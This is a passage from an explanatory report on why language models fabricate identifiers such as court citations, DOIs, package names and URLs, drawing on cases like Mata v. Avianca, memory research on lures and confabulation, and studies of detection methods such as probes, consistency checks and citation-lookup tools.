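*Mata* is also the best-known example of invented citations. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Castel's opinion lists what the citations actually lead to, including these three.

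| Invented case | Citation in the brief | Decision at that place |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, D.C. Circuit, 2019 |
| *Miller v. United Airlines* | 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, Third Circuit, 1999 |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air* | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, D.D.C., 2012 |

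The citations look like well-informed guesses. Each name combines a real airline with an ordinary surname, as in a lawsuit by a passenger. Each reporter fits the kind of court, and each year fits the volume. The first two page numbers fall in the middle of opinions from other appeals courts. The third citation matches a real decision in everything but the name, including the court, year and first page. ChatGPT may have retained that citation without the name, or the match may be a coincidence.

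A made-up page number in a court citation usually points to a real case, because nearly every page of a reporter belongs to some decision. Someone who checks only whether 925 F.3d 1339 exists will find that it does.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, count a citation as hallucinated if its name and its reporter reference belong to different cases. In one court filing, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, a Pennsylvania decision of 27 March 2019, as 2019 WL 1396975, a number from the subscription database Westlaw. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided the following day. If Westlaw numbers decisions roughly in date order, these apparently arbitrary numbers follow a pattern, and the wrong number still fits it.

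### Which cases models get wrong

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues studied how older models answered questions about federal cases. Rao and colleagues report that the study covered 15,000 cases and that the share of wrong answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from district courts, which hold trials. They also did better on prominent cases. This matches what Niimi found for research papers, since people write far more about Supreme Court decisions than about most trial rulings.

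Dahl and colleagues identified some errors by asking a model the same question twice and checking whether the answers agreed. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers, all about what a court had decided. The models had been consistent on 115, but only 42 of the 300 were right. At least 73 answers were therefore both consistent and wrong, which suggests that a model can repeat legal errors as consistently as it repeats certain false package names.

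In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the early models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The increase is too large to be chance, but the experiment covered only one company's models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

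The cases cited also changed. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. Obscure cases are harder for people to verify, and the experiments on citation counts give reason to expect more errors in them. But a shift towards obscure cases cannot by itself explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, because the GPT-4o releases had both the lowest median and the lowest error rate. More frequent guessing would fit the result, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

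Newer models also put more citations in each document, which increases the chance that at least one is false. If each model wrote one document per task, the documents in the experiment contained about 11 citations on average. If errors are independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's error rate, compared with 53% at GPT-5.1's rate.

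### How many cases reach the courts

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, is a public database of court decisions about AI-generated false material, mostly citations. It includes only cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, apart from a few that Charlotin adds at his discretion. It therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

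The reported number of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings rose from 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that such filings were growing steadily, but Robert reports a decline within the year. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he does not consider the problem major given how many cases courts handle.

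The decline may be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters may grow too. Courts also take time to rule on a filing, so a decision from this autumn may concern errors made by a model from last spring.

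In 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in October, someone cited a real authority for a claim it does not support (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were still the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

Demir also tested whether six language models would choose a plausible but wrong holding (a statement of what a court decided). Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and several holdings, and the model had to choose the one that belonged to the case cited in the passage. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". The models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. When the right holding was present, they answered "none of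 these" less than 8% of the time.

The replacement holdings work like lures because they resemble the missing answer. But Demir selected them by wording, as the original test's designers had selected the other wrong options, and included no questions with only unrelated holdings. The results therefore show that the models tended to choose a holding rather than reject every option, but not how much the resemblance contributed.

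### How predictable the errors are

Knowing which part of an identifier will fail is easier than knowing what a model will write there. If a model chooses among several wrong values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two independent attempts produce the same one is:

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model spreads its wrong package names over three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two wrong answers will agree 46% of the time. If it picks the first page of a court decision from 1,000 equally likely numbers, two wrong answers will agree 0.1% of the time.

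In an early report on ChatGPT, from 2023, Alkaissi and McFarlane asked it for references on a medical topic, and it invented all five titles it gave. Rao and colleagues recount that when asked again, ChatGPT repeated the titles but changed the years and the PubMed IDs, which are serial numbers in a large index of medical papers. The titles consist of ordinary words and stayed fixed, like the stable package names, while the serial numbers in the same references changed, as expected of arbitrary identifiers.

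Package names are the most predictable of the three, because the same false name often recurs across runs and even across models from different companies. A list of the 104 shared names would have caught 42% of the false mentions in Churilov's sample, though a list drawn from one sample would probably catch fewer in another. In invented court citations, the reporter, volume and year can be expected to agree, but the page number is hard to predict. A list of past inventions would therefore help less. Searching for impossible combinations of reporter, volume and year would also help less, since the invented citations in *Mata* contain none.

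Errors in URLs probably vary by site. Errors in addresses that end in the words of a headline should resemble those in package names, and errors in addresses that end in a code such as `1mw196tn` should resemble those in page numbers. Rao and colleagues' figures cannot confirm this, because they are for whole URLs and do not show how often the same false one recurs.

A wrong identifier is more likely to match something real when more of the possible values are in use. Almost all page numbers in court reporters and PubMed IDs are taken, so a guess usually leads to a real but unrelated document. Most possible package names and web addresses are unused, so a guess usually leads nowhere unless someone has since registered the name.

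## Other explanations and the limits of the comparison

The wrong details in fabricated identifiers are often consistent with the rest of the reference, as a schema account predicts. GPT-4.1's volume numbers matched its wrong years, and the law reporters cited for ChatGPT's invented cases matched their courts. But at least four other explanations also predict well-formed identifiers with wrong details, so researchers can distinguish between the explanations only where they predict different errors.

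| Explanation | Source of the error | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The model has learned what normally fills each slot and how the slots relate | The wrong value suits the rest of the reference, even if that exact combination never occurred in training |
| Token frequency | Some strings are very common in the training data | The same common values turn up everywhere, whether or not they suit the rest |
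| Interference | A similar stored item supplies the value | The wrong value belongs to a particular real neighbour, and adding similar items increases errors |
| Pressure to answer | Training or the prompt favours an answer over a blank | Allowing a blank reduces errors but does not change which wrong values appear |
| Agreement with the user | The question presupposes something false | A neutral question removes the error, and odd suggestions succeed as often as typical ones |

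Suppose a model is asked for the DOI of a 2012 article, which contains the year 2011, and has not memorised it. If the model relied on frequency alone, it would write the most common year in that journal's DOIs, perhaps 2019, and would do the same for every other article in the journal. If it relied on a schema, it would write 2012, because the year in a DOI usually matches the year of publication. Interference would produce the year from a similar paper's DOI, probably along with that paper's final digits.

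The studies of reference lists did not sort errors this way, but some of their results help distinguish between the explanations. Frequency can explain why fabricated references favour famous authors, but not why GPT-4.1's volume numbers fit both the journal and the year. In the re-audit of survey papers, most faulty identifiers belonged to a different work. Interference predicts this, though the people writing the surveys may have pasted some of the wrong links themselves.

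Pressure to answer explains some errors better than others. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, permission to answer "I don't know" removed most confident errors on facts the models apparently lacked, but hardly affected errors on facts they could sometimes recall. Agreement with the user could explain the film experiment, where models accepted a suggested dinosaur about as readily as a suggested Hitler reference. It can also explain why a model discusses an invented paper, but not which digits it writes in a DOI, because the user does not suggest any. Pressure and agreement therefore mainly affect whether a model answers, and the other explanations address what it writes.

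### What "schema" adds

A sceptic can object that "schema" is only a new name for high probability, because a language model always writes a probable continuation. This is right for some slots. The letters j.jml. follow 10.1016/ in thousands of training examples, so we can explain why a model writes them without referring to meaning.

The best reply is that a schema also covers roles and relations, so it should produce predictable answers even with strings the model has never seen. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, show that next-token prediction can produce such knowledge. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on routes through 100,000 three-by-three grids with random two-letter labels for the locations. In a new grid with new labels, the model could work out that going east from *ab* to *cd* and then west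 leads back to *ab*. It made similar inferences about family trees. The frequency of particular letter pairs could not have supplied these answers. But the inferences were correct, so they do not show that errors in identifiers arise in the same way.

In another experiment, which did produce errors, Spens and Burgess trained separate copies of Mistral 7B, a larger language model, on Wikipedia articles about health, sport, politics, nature or the universe. They then trained every copy on Bartlett's "War of the Ghosts" and had each one continue the story from its opening words. The health copy added a doctor who bandaged the man's wound, and the sport copy added a football match. Only the background training differed between copies, so the design resembles testing the same lure after its own list and after an unrelated one. But sports articles also make the word "football" more common in the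 training data, so word frequency could explain much of this result.

Frequency explains the changes in how stories end less well. Spens and Burgess gave the model short stories that stopped too early or continued past their natural ending. It tended to complete the stories that stopped early and cut the extra material from those that ran on, as people do with films. One story broke off while Jake was playing at an audition, and in the model's version the band accepted him. The model still produced this ending one probable token at a time, and "schema" describes what it had learned about stories that made those tokens probable.

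The evidence on identifiers is mixed. Models can match journal volumes to years, but they are worse at reproducing the usual make-up of a research team.

### Memory as generation and compression

Spens and Burgess proposed a model of human memory in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (2024). In the model, an exact store represents the hippocampus, a brain region people need to form new memories of events. It records an experience after one exposure and later replays it to a generative network, which represents the cortex. The network learns to rebuild experiences from a small set of variables, so it retains what they have in common better than what is specific to each.

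The simulations reproduced several human distortions. Handwritten digits became more typical of their class when the network rebuilt them. Pictures with an unusually close or distant view shifted towards the usual view, and the network recalled an ambiguous shape as a cube or a sphere depending on the label stored with it. It also recalled critical lures more often after longer word lists, as people do.

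In a fuller version of the model, the exact store keeps only the details that the generative network predicts badly. Such a memory would reconstruct a DOI's publisher code from the schema and store only exceptions, such as the 2020 in the DOI of an article dated 2021. This could help explain why people often remember unusual objects well. A language model without access to documents has no separate exact store, so there is less reason to expect it to remember exceptions well.

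The 2024 simulations did not include forgetting in the exact store or any limit on its capacity. They also represented word lists as word counts, which ignore order, whereas a DOI depends on the order of its characters. The 2026 model handles sequences but still leaves out forgetting and failed retrieval in the exact store. Its language model also forgot old stories faster than people would. Spens and Burgess say explicitly that they are not arguing that language models mirror the brain.

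*Optimal forgetting* treats similar distortions as the result of efficient compression. It uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how much error a given amount of storage must cause. Its networks learn to minimise this sum:

error + β × storage

With more training on chess positions, a network became much better at rebuilding positions from real games but improved less on boards with shuffled pieces. Human players show the same pattern. Stronger compression (a larger β) made ambiguous sketches look more like the category named in their label. Longer delays have the same effect in people. The last digits of a DOI are more like a shuffled board, because experience with other DOIs does little to help in remembering them.

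Compression alone does not explain drift towards typical values. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider facts with no pattern at all. There are N questions with K equally likely answers each, and a model has seen the answers to M of them and can store B bits. They prove that:

error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

Here δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on facts in the model's training data, given B/M bits for each. Storing a random digit exactly takes 3.32 bits. With half that space per digit, a model must get at least 26% of the digits wrong. If its training data included the digits for 800 of 1,000 papers, its error rate over all 1,000 is at least 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 39%. More than half of those errors are on papers in the training data.

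In this setting no digit is more typical than another, so errors cannot drift towards a usual value. A schema account is needed only when some values are more common or more fitting than others. The researchers also taught Qwen3-8B random facts about made-up names through a small set of added weights. With the size of this set fixed, errors on the taught facts rose as the researchers added more facts. Because a larger load can increase errors even when the items do not resemble each other, a test of interference needs a control condition with the same number of dissimilar items.

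Limited storage also affects recognition. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse a memory that has to tell random facts from a far larger number of plausible non-facts. They prove that, when the memory is too small and the standard training penalty measures its errors, the best strategy is to accept every fact with high confidence and some of the non-facts with the same confidence. For a simple memory that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the non-facts, the storage needed per fact is:

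log₂(1/ε) bits

With 10 bits per DOI, the memory accepts about one false DOI in 1,000. If every real DOI has 1,000 plausible false neighbours, the memory accepts roughly as many false DOIs as real ones. Guo and Li report the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger models trained on invented IDs and on ISBNs (book identifiers).

Guo and Li describe a memory that accepts false strings regardless of how typical they are, which offers another alternative to the schema account. In Jung and Gonen's experiment, a false name's resemblance to real ones explained little of how readily models fabricated facts about it. Errors of the kind Guo and Li describe could explain some of the remaining variation. However, their proof treats all strings alike, which real language models do not.

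### Different errors with digits

People and models also make different mistakes when they recall numbers. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. One task was to recall a series of digits in order. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model perfectly recalled every series, up to 20 digits.

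Some models made errors when the researchers told them to imitate a person with limited memory. On average, 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. These models often changed only one or two digits in the middle, for example writing 67268827499 for 67260827499. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people and 56% for models. Models that had to answer from their own short notes differed from people in the opposite direction. They often stopped early, and after one wrong digit the next was wrong 94% of the time.

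The 87% describes models pretending to forget digits that were still in the prompt, so it is better evidence of how models imitate human error than of how their own memory fails. This weakens the contrast with people, even though a fabricated DOI also tends to have the right length and a few wrong digits. The task also gave people no fixed format, whereas someone filling in a DOI can often see from similar ones how many digits it needs. A fairer comparison would give people the correct number of blanks and have models recall numbers they had learned in training.

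### Forced guesses

A model's invented DOI may be closer to the guess a person makes when an interviewer won't accept "I don't know" than to a false memory. Few people memorise DOIs, and if asked for one, most would presumably say they don't know it.

In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza published the first experiment on forced confabulation, in which an interviewer makes people invent answers. The 2023 review *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes the design. Children and adults watched a film clip and answered questions about it, including some about things that never happened, such as what a thief had stolen when there was no theft. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while a control group answered only when sure. A week later, the researchers asked everyone which details they had talked about and which they had seen in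 the film. People in the forced group often claimed to have seen details they had made up, and young children did so most.

Zaragoza and colleagues later found that this happened more often when the interviewer had told people their invented answer was right. In 2008, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza made participants invent whole events. The participants resisted strongly, and a week later they had formed few false memories. After eight weeks, however, they volunteered the invented events as real nearly half the time.

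These results may not apply to emotionally neutral material such as a DOI. *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* notes that most forced-fabrication studies use upsetting events because they are modelled on the questioning of witnesses. People more readily absorb false information from others when it concerns negative events, but it is unclear whether the same holds for details they invent themselves.

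The answers people give under pressure can resemble a model's. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory on subjects such as programming, finance and medicine. Asked about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows, the person described a way of splitting work between machines. The answer had the form of a technical explanation but the wrong content. However, Marín matched the length of each answer to that of a correct one, which may have encouraged complete-sounding explanations. The study also had only one participant, so it cannot show how common such errors are.

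In forced fabrication, people first give an answer they know they have invented, and some of them later remember it as real. A model's invented DOI corresponds at most to the first answer, since answering a question does not normally change the model's weights. The false memory has a counterpart only if the output returns as input, for example when someone trains a new model on papers that contain false references.

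Agents that keep notes offer another counterpart. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined agents that write down why they failed at a task and read the notes before trying again. In one simulated household, an agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. It kept acting on them even though the simulation restated the real task at each attempt.

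That case came from 16 tasks in which the agent, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, largely repeated its old notes. None of its 121 notes on those tasks mentioned the right object. Erasing the notes helped in only two of the 16 tasks, because the agent also failed the others without notes. With GPT-4o mini, every note mentioned the right object. False notes can therefore cause further errors, but they explained few of the failures in this test.

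### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

In psychiatry, hallucination means perceiving something that isn't there, whereas confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give three reasons why many writers prefer "confabulation" for language models. The word does not imply that a model perceives anything, it is more considerate of people with mental illness and does not suggest malice, and it also applies to the everyday errors of healthy people. They acknowledge that both words compare models to people. Medical writers have objected that "hallucination" is stigmatising and that "confabulation" also has human associations.

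For the point about malice, they cite a 2023 article by the psychiatrist Robin Emsley, who argues for a different pair of words. The title calls ChatGPT's errors "fabrications and falsifications", but "fabrication" can also suggest intent in ordinary English.

Sui and colleagues define confabulation as an impulse to turn incomplete information into a coherent story, and argue that it can be useful. In three collections of dialogue, responses labelled as hallucinations scored higher than accurate ones on a measure of how story-like they were. In one collection, hallucinated responses scored 0.62 and accurate ones 0.52, but people had written those responses. Where ChatGPT had written the false responses, the gap was only 0.02.

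Researchers who use "confabulation" disagree about what it covers. A false DOI that a model repeats confidently each time a question is reworded would count for Kim and colleagues, but probably not under Marín's formal definition, which requires an answer to depart from the vocabulary and form of plausible ones. Dixit and colleagues require the agent to store and reuse the false content, and Sui and colleagues require something like a story, which would exclude a DOI. Rates of confabulation from these studies therefore cannot be compared with one another.

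### Korsakoff syndrome

Borrill (2026) makes the strongest claim for the clinical parallel in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, published in March. Korsakoff syndrome is a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), and some patients fill gaps in their memory with events that never happened. Borrill calls the parallel with language models formal, "not metaphorical", and argues that in both cases a system moves forward without checking what it has produced, and only an outsider can detect the error.

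A formal equivalence would need a mapping between the states of a patient's memory and those of a model, and a proof that the two change in corresponding ways. Borrill offers a five-row table and an unproved proposition, and reports no data from patients or models.

The rows do not establish the equivalence either. A model also writes true answers one token at a time, so this way of writing cannot by itself explain the false ones. In Artificial Analysis' tests, leading models that all write this way differed greatly in how often they guessed. Another row pairs a patient's sincere belief with a model's fluent style, which are different properties. The last row gives different causes, brain damage for patients and architecture for models. Borrill also simplifies the brain damage by placing it in the hippocampus. The disease mainly affects the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, which are connected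 to the hippocampus.

Lure experiments allow a better test. In 1996, Daniel Schacter, Mieke Verfaellie and a colleague gave Roediger and McDermott's word lists to people with amnesia, some of whom had Korsakoff syndrome. The patients falsely recognised fewer critical lures than healthy people. In a 1998 experiment, the researchers presented and tested the same lists several times. False recognition fell in healthy people but rose in the Korsakoff patients, who apparently grew more familiar with each list's theme without remembering the exact words well enough to reject the lure.

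Researchers could run the same test on a model by training it repeatedly on a set of real DOIs and checking after each round how often it accepts false ones that differ by one digit. If false acceptances rose with repetition, the model would resemble the Korsakoff patients in this respect, and if they fell, it would resemble the healthy group.

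## Detecting fabricated identifiers

Detecting a fabricated identifier requires only some measurable difference between false identifiers and real ones, not an explanation of why the model fabricated it. Researchers have looked for that difference in the model's internal activity, in how its answers vary between attempts, and in outside records such as library databases.

### Signals inside the model

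The features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 respond to unfamiliar names of several kinds, from basketball players to songs. A developer might therefore hope to detect any fabrication by monitoring one general signal. Chen and colleagues tested how general such signals are within references. They put tags around each field, ran the references through Qwen2.5-32B and recorded its hidden states, which are the numbers that each of the model's 64 layers computes for every token. For each field, they then trained a separate probe, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the field is wrong.

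The researchers tested the probes on topics they had left out of the training data. They report the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong entry higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the fields they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields. For example, a probe that could recognise wrong titles was nearly useless for DOIs.

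A general monitor would be hard to build if each slot has its own signal, because a developer would have to collect labelled examples and train a new probe for every slot of every kind of identifier. Probes trained on journal references might miss false docket numbers entirely. A signal that the model has information about a paper would not be enough either. Qwen2.5-32B got titles right about three times as often as author lists, so most of its references with a correct title had an incorrect author list.

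This result does not rule out a general signal, however. A probe trained only on titles can rely on anything that correlates with wrong titles, including the words in them, and may miss a signal that titles share with DOIs. The probe for years may have had a similar problem. It worked best at the second layer, which mostly reflects the token itself and its neighbours, and got worse in later layers, so it may have learned little more than that recent years are more often wrong. Training one probe on all five fields together would be a fairer test. The separation also depends on the model, since the probes transferred noticeably better between fields when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral Small.

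In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single probe to detect factual errors of all kinds in Gemma 2. The probe outperformed existing methods on two sets of general questions, but they did not test it on identifiers.

All these methods need access to the model's internal activity. The developer has this access, but an editor with a finished manuscript does not, and usually doesn't even know which model the author used.

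### Agreement between answers

Anyone who can use a model can check its references by asking about them repeatedly. Ayush Agrawal and colleagues tested this approach in 2023. They asked models directly whether a paper existed, and indirectly by giving its title and asking who wrote it. They asked the indirect question several times in separate conversations and compared the answers. A model that has learned a real paper should name the same authors each time, but its answers should vary for an invented paper because it has to make up the names.

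Rao and colleagues report that the models gave inconsistent authors for fabricated papers and accurate ones for real papers. Fabrication was common at the time, ranging from 47% of titles for GPT-4 to 77% for a small Llama 2 model. The method works because repeated answers show how widely a model's probabilities are spread, which a single answer cannot show.

Xu and colleagues measured a simpler kind of agreement by repeating whole requests for references. For each model and each version of the request, they pooled the references from all the runs and computed:

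stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ number of references)

If the runs produce 40 real references with 17 different titles, 23 of the 40 repeat an earlier title, so the stability is 0.58. The researchers computed stability separately for real and fabricated references. The table shows the averages for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Stability of real references | Stability of fabricated references |
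|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Real references recurred more often than fabricated ones in all 13 models. The score tends to rise with the number of references because a larger pool offers more chances for a repeat, which could inflate the score for real references in an accurate model such as DeepSeek. Pool size cannot explain the results for Phi-4, because 87% of that model's references were fabricated and its real ones still recurred far more often.

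Naser used agreement across repeated attempts and across models to filter references. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models helped even more. Titles that only one model gave matched 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles from three or more models.

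These figures may be too favourable. If they include the task in which the models picked papers from a list in the prompt, many of the repeated references are real only because several models copied them from that list. The filter also discards real references, since more than a quarter of those that appeared only once were real. Xu and colleagues found that the references that recurred most were famous papers, so an author who kept only repeated references would cite well-known work and lose much of the rest.

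### Errors that repeat

Agreement tests can miss errors that recur in every sample. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) lists this as a weakness, along with the need to generate many answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that existing detectors also miss consistent errors. Across 16 models, the detectors' scores clearly distinguished answers that varied with the prompt from answers that stayed the same, but they did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

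A schema account predicts which errors a model will repeat. In the earlier example, a model that has not memorised the DOI of Chang and Brainerd's review writes the wrong year, 2021, with probability 0.65 and the right year, 2020, with probability 0.30. If an editor accepts any year that appears in at least two of three attempts, the wrong year will pass 72% of the time and the right one 22%. The last three digits will hardly ever agree, so the editor would still reject the DOI as a whole. Checking for agreement therefore works well for arbitrary slots but poorly for slots that follow a pattern, such as the year.

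Package names have no arbitrary slots that could expose the error, and many of the invented names in Spracklen and colleagues' study appeared in every attempt. Checking whether models agree would also miss some invented names, because all five of Churilov's models produced the same 104. Comparing titles alone would also have missed all five paper titles that ChatGPT invented for Alkaissi and McFarlane, because it gave the same ones twice.

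### Looking up titles

Looking up a reference can catch an error no matter how often the model repeats it. Xu and colleagues' program, CiteVerifier, extracts the title from a reference and searches for it in a computer science index, then in Google Scholar and then on the open web. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to extract the details again, in case it extracted them wrongly the first time. It compares titles by edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. A reference passes if its title is more than 90% similar to a real one.

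The program's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, depended heavily on what it checked. The researchers examined 400 of the references it had flagged in language model output and found that 392 (98%) were fabricated. In published papers, it flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and found that only 739 (29%) were invalid. The rest were 1,301 real academic works and 490 websites or other non-academic sources.

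The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the valid references in published papers. Even so, most of its flags in those papers were wrong, because only roughly one in 3,000 of the references was false, compared with about half of the references from the language models. An editor who checks published or nearly finished papers can expect most flags to be wrong.

The number of missed errors is less certain. The researchers also checked 400 references that had passed and found none invalid, but the error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. That would mean about 16,000 missed references, many times the number found.

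Other checkers have similar gaps. The program in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) searches a single index, Semantic Scholar. It classed 66 of 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as likely fabrications and 28 as partial matches, and missed six. All 100 were false, so the test does not measure how often the program flags real references. Naser's program searched three databases, but a web search by another model found that eight of 75 references the program had labelled hallucinated were real.

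Tests with artificial errors can also make a checker look better than it is. Rao and colleagues report that the program described in *CiteAudit* was right about 97% of references in a generated test and 90% in real cases. They also report results for GPT-5.2 on the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of errors that a checker finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

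GPT-5.2 scored 96% on the generated test and 33% on the real cases.

### Resolving DOIs and URLs

A program can check whether a DOI is registered, but this alone is weak evidence of whether a reference is fabricated. Most of the faulty identifiers in the re-audit of survey papers belonged to a different work, so checking only whether each identifier worked would have missed them. The program also has to retrieve the record behind the DOI and compare its title and authors with those in the reference. An invalid DOI does not prove that the paper is invented. Rao and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o's references on mental health in which 45% of the references to real papers contained errors such as invalid DOIs.

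For URLs, Rao and colleagues turned their archive check into a small program called urlhealth. It checks the archive only when the server replies "page not found", and classifies the address as dead or likely hallucinated. After any other error or a failed connection, it classifies the address as unknown.

The program classified about 20% of the unique URLs in the larger test as unknown. The researchers opened 600 of these in an ordinary browser and found that 32% showed the page, 57% led to a working site that blocked access, and 11% were dead. The sites that scholars cite most are the hardest for the program to check, because many publishers block automated requests.

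The program may catch an invented URL on a real site, because the site returns "page not found", but it classes a URL with an invented domain as unknown, because the connection fails. In the browser test, nearly half of the failed connections were dead addresses, compared with 0.3% of the addresses where the server had refused access. An editor with limited time should therefore check failed connections before blocked pages.

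### Checking court citations

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test of legal citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. The errors were citations to nonexistent cases, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers within a case, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The researchers also added 300 statements written by language models about what a court had decided, and checked them by hand. They kept 390 of the 1,300 items for testing.

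Researchers gave several models tools to search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and for comparison also ran most of them without the tools.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with tools | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5, with tools | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5, without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with tools | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
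| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without tools | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with tools | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |

With tools, GPT-5 found the most errors, but nearly 60% of its flags were wrong. Claude Code missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. Tools helped Gemini find more errors but lowered its precision so much that its F1 score fell.

Gaps in the free databases explain some of the false alarms. The test contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of these as false. GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, because it more often looked for the case elsewhere before deciding. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain why GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. A commercial database would fill many of these gaps, but people who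 represent themselves in court usually can't afford one.

The models also flagged more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs, so a few of the supposed false alarms may have been correct.

All but one of the models with tools detected over 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. But the nonexistent cases may have been unusually easy to detect, because the researchers created them by changing the volume, series or page to implausible values. One example cites volume 446 of the fourth series of the *California Reporter*. The invented citations in *Mata*, by contrast, had volumes that fitted their years and courts. In memory research terms, the nonexistent cases in this test were unrelated new items instead of lures.

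Even when a cited case exists, somebody still has to check that it supports the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full text of a New York decision and a one-line description of it, and asked whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. Performance dropped most when the description mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cites. Such a precedent closely resembles a critical lure, because it fits the text but never appears in it, and it caused errors even though the models had been given the full text.

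### Ranking by typicality

Checking every identifier takes time, so an editor might start with those that look most like reconstructions. Typicality alone is a poor guide, because typical identifiers are usually real, just as typical objects were usually present in Steyvers and Hemmer's photographs. A typical value is suspicious only if it is more common among false identifiers than among real ones.

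Suppose that 10% of a manuscript's DOIs from one journal are wrong. Suppose also that the year in the DOI matches the year of publication in 65% of the wrong DOIs but only 20% of the right ones, because the journal usually assigns a DOI the year before it publishes the paper. Then 27% of the DOIs with matching years are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. An editor who checks the DOIs with matching years first will find errors much faster. This method would not help with a journal in which the years always match.

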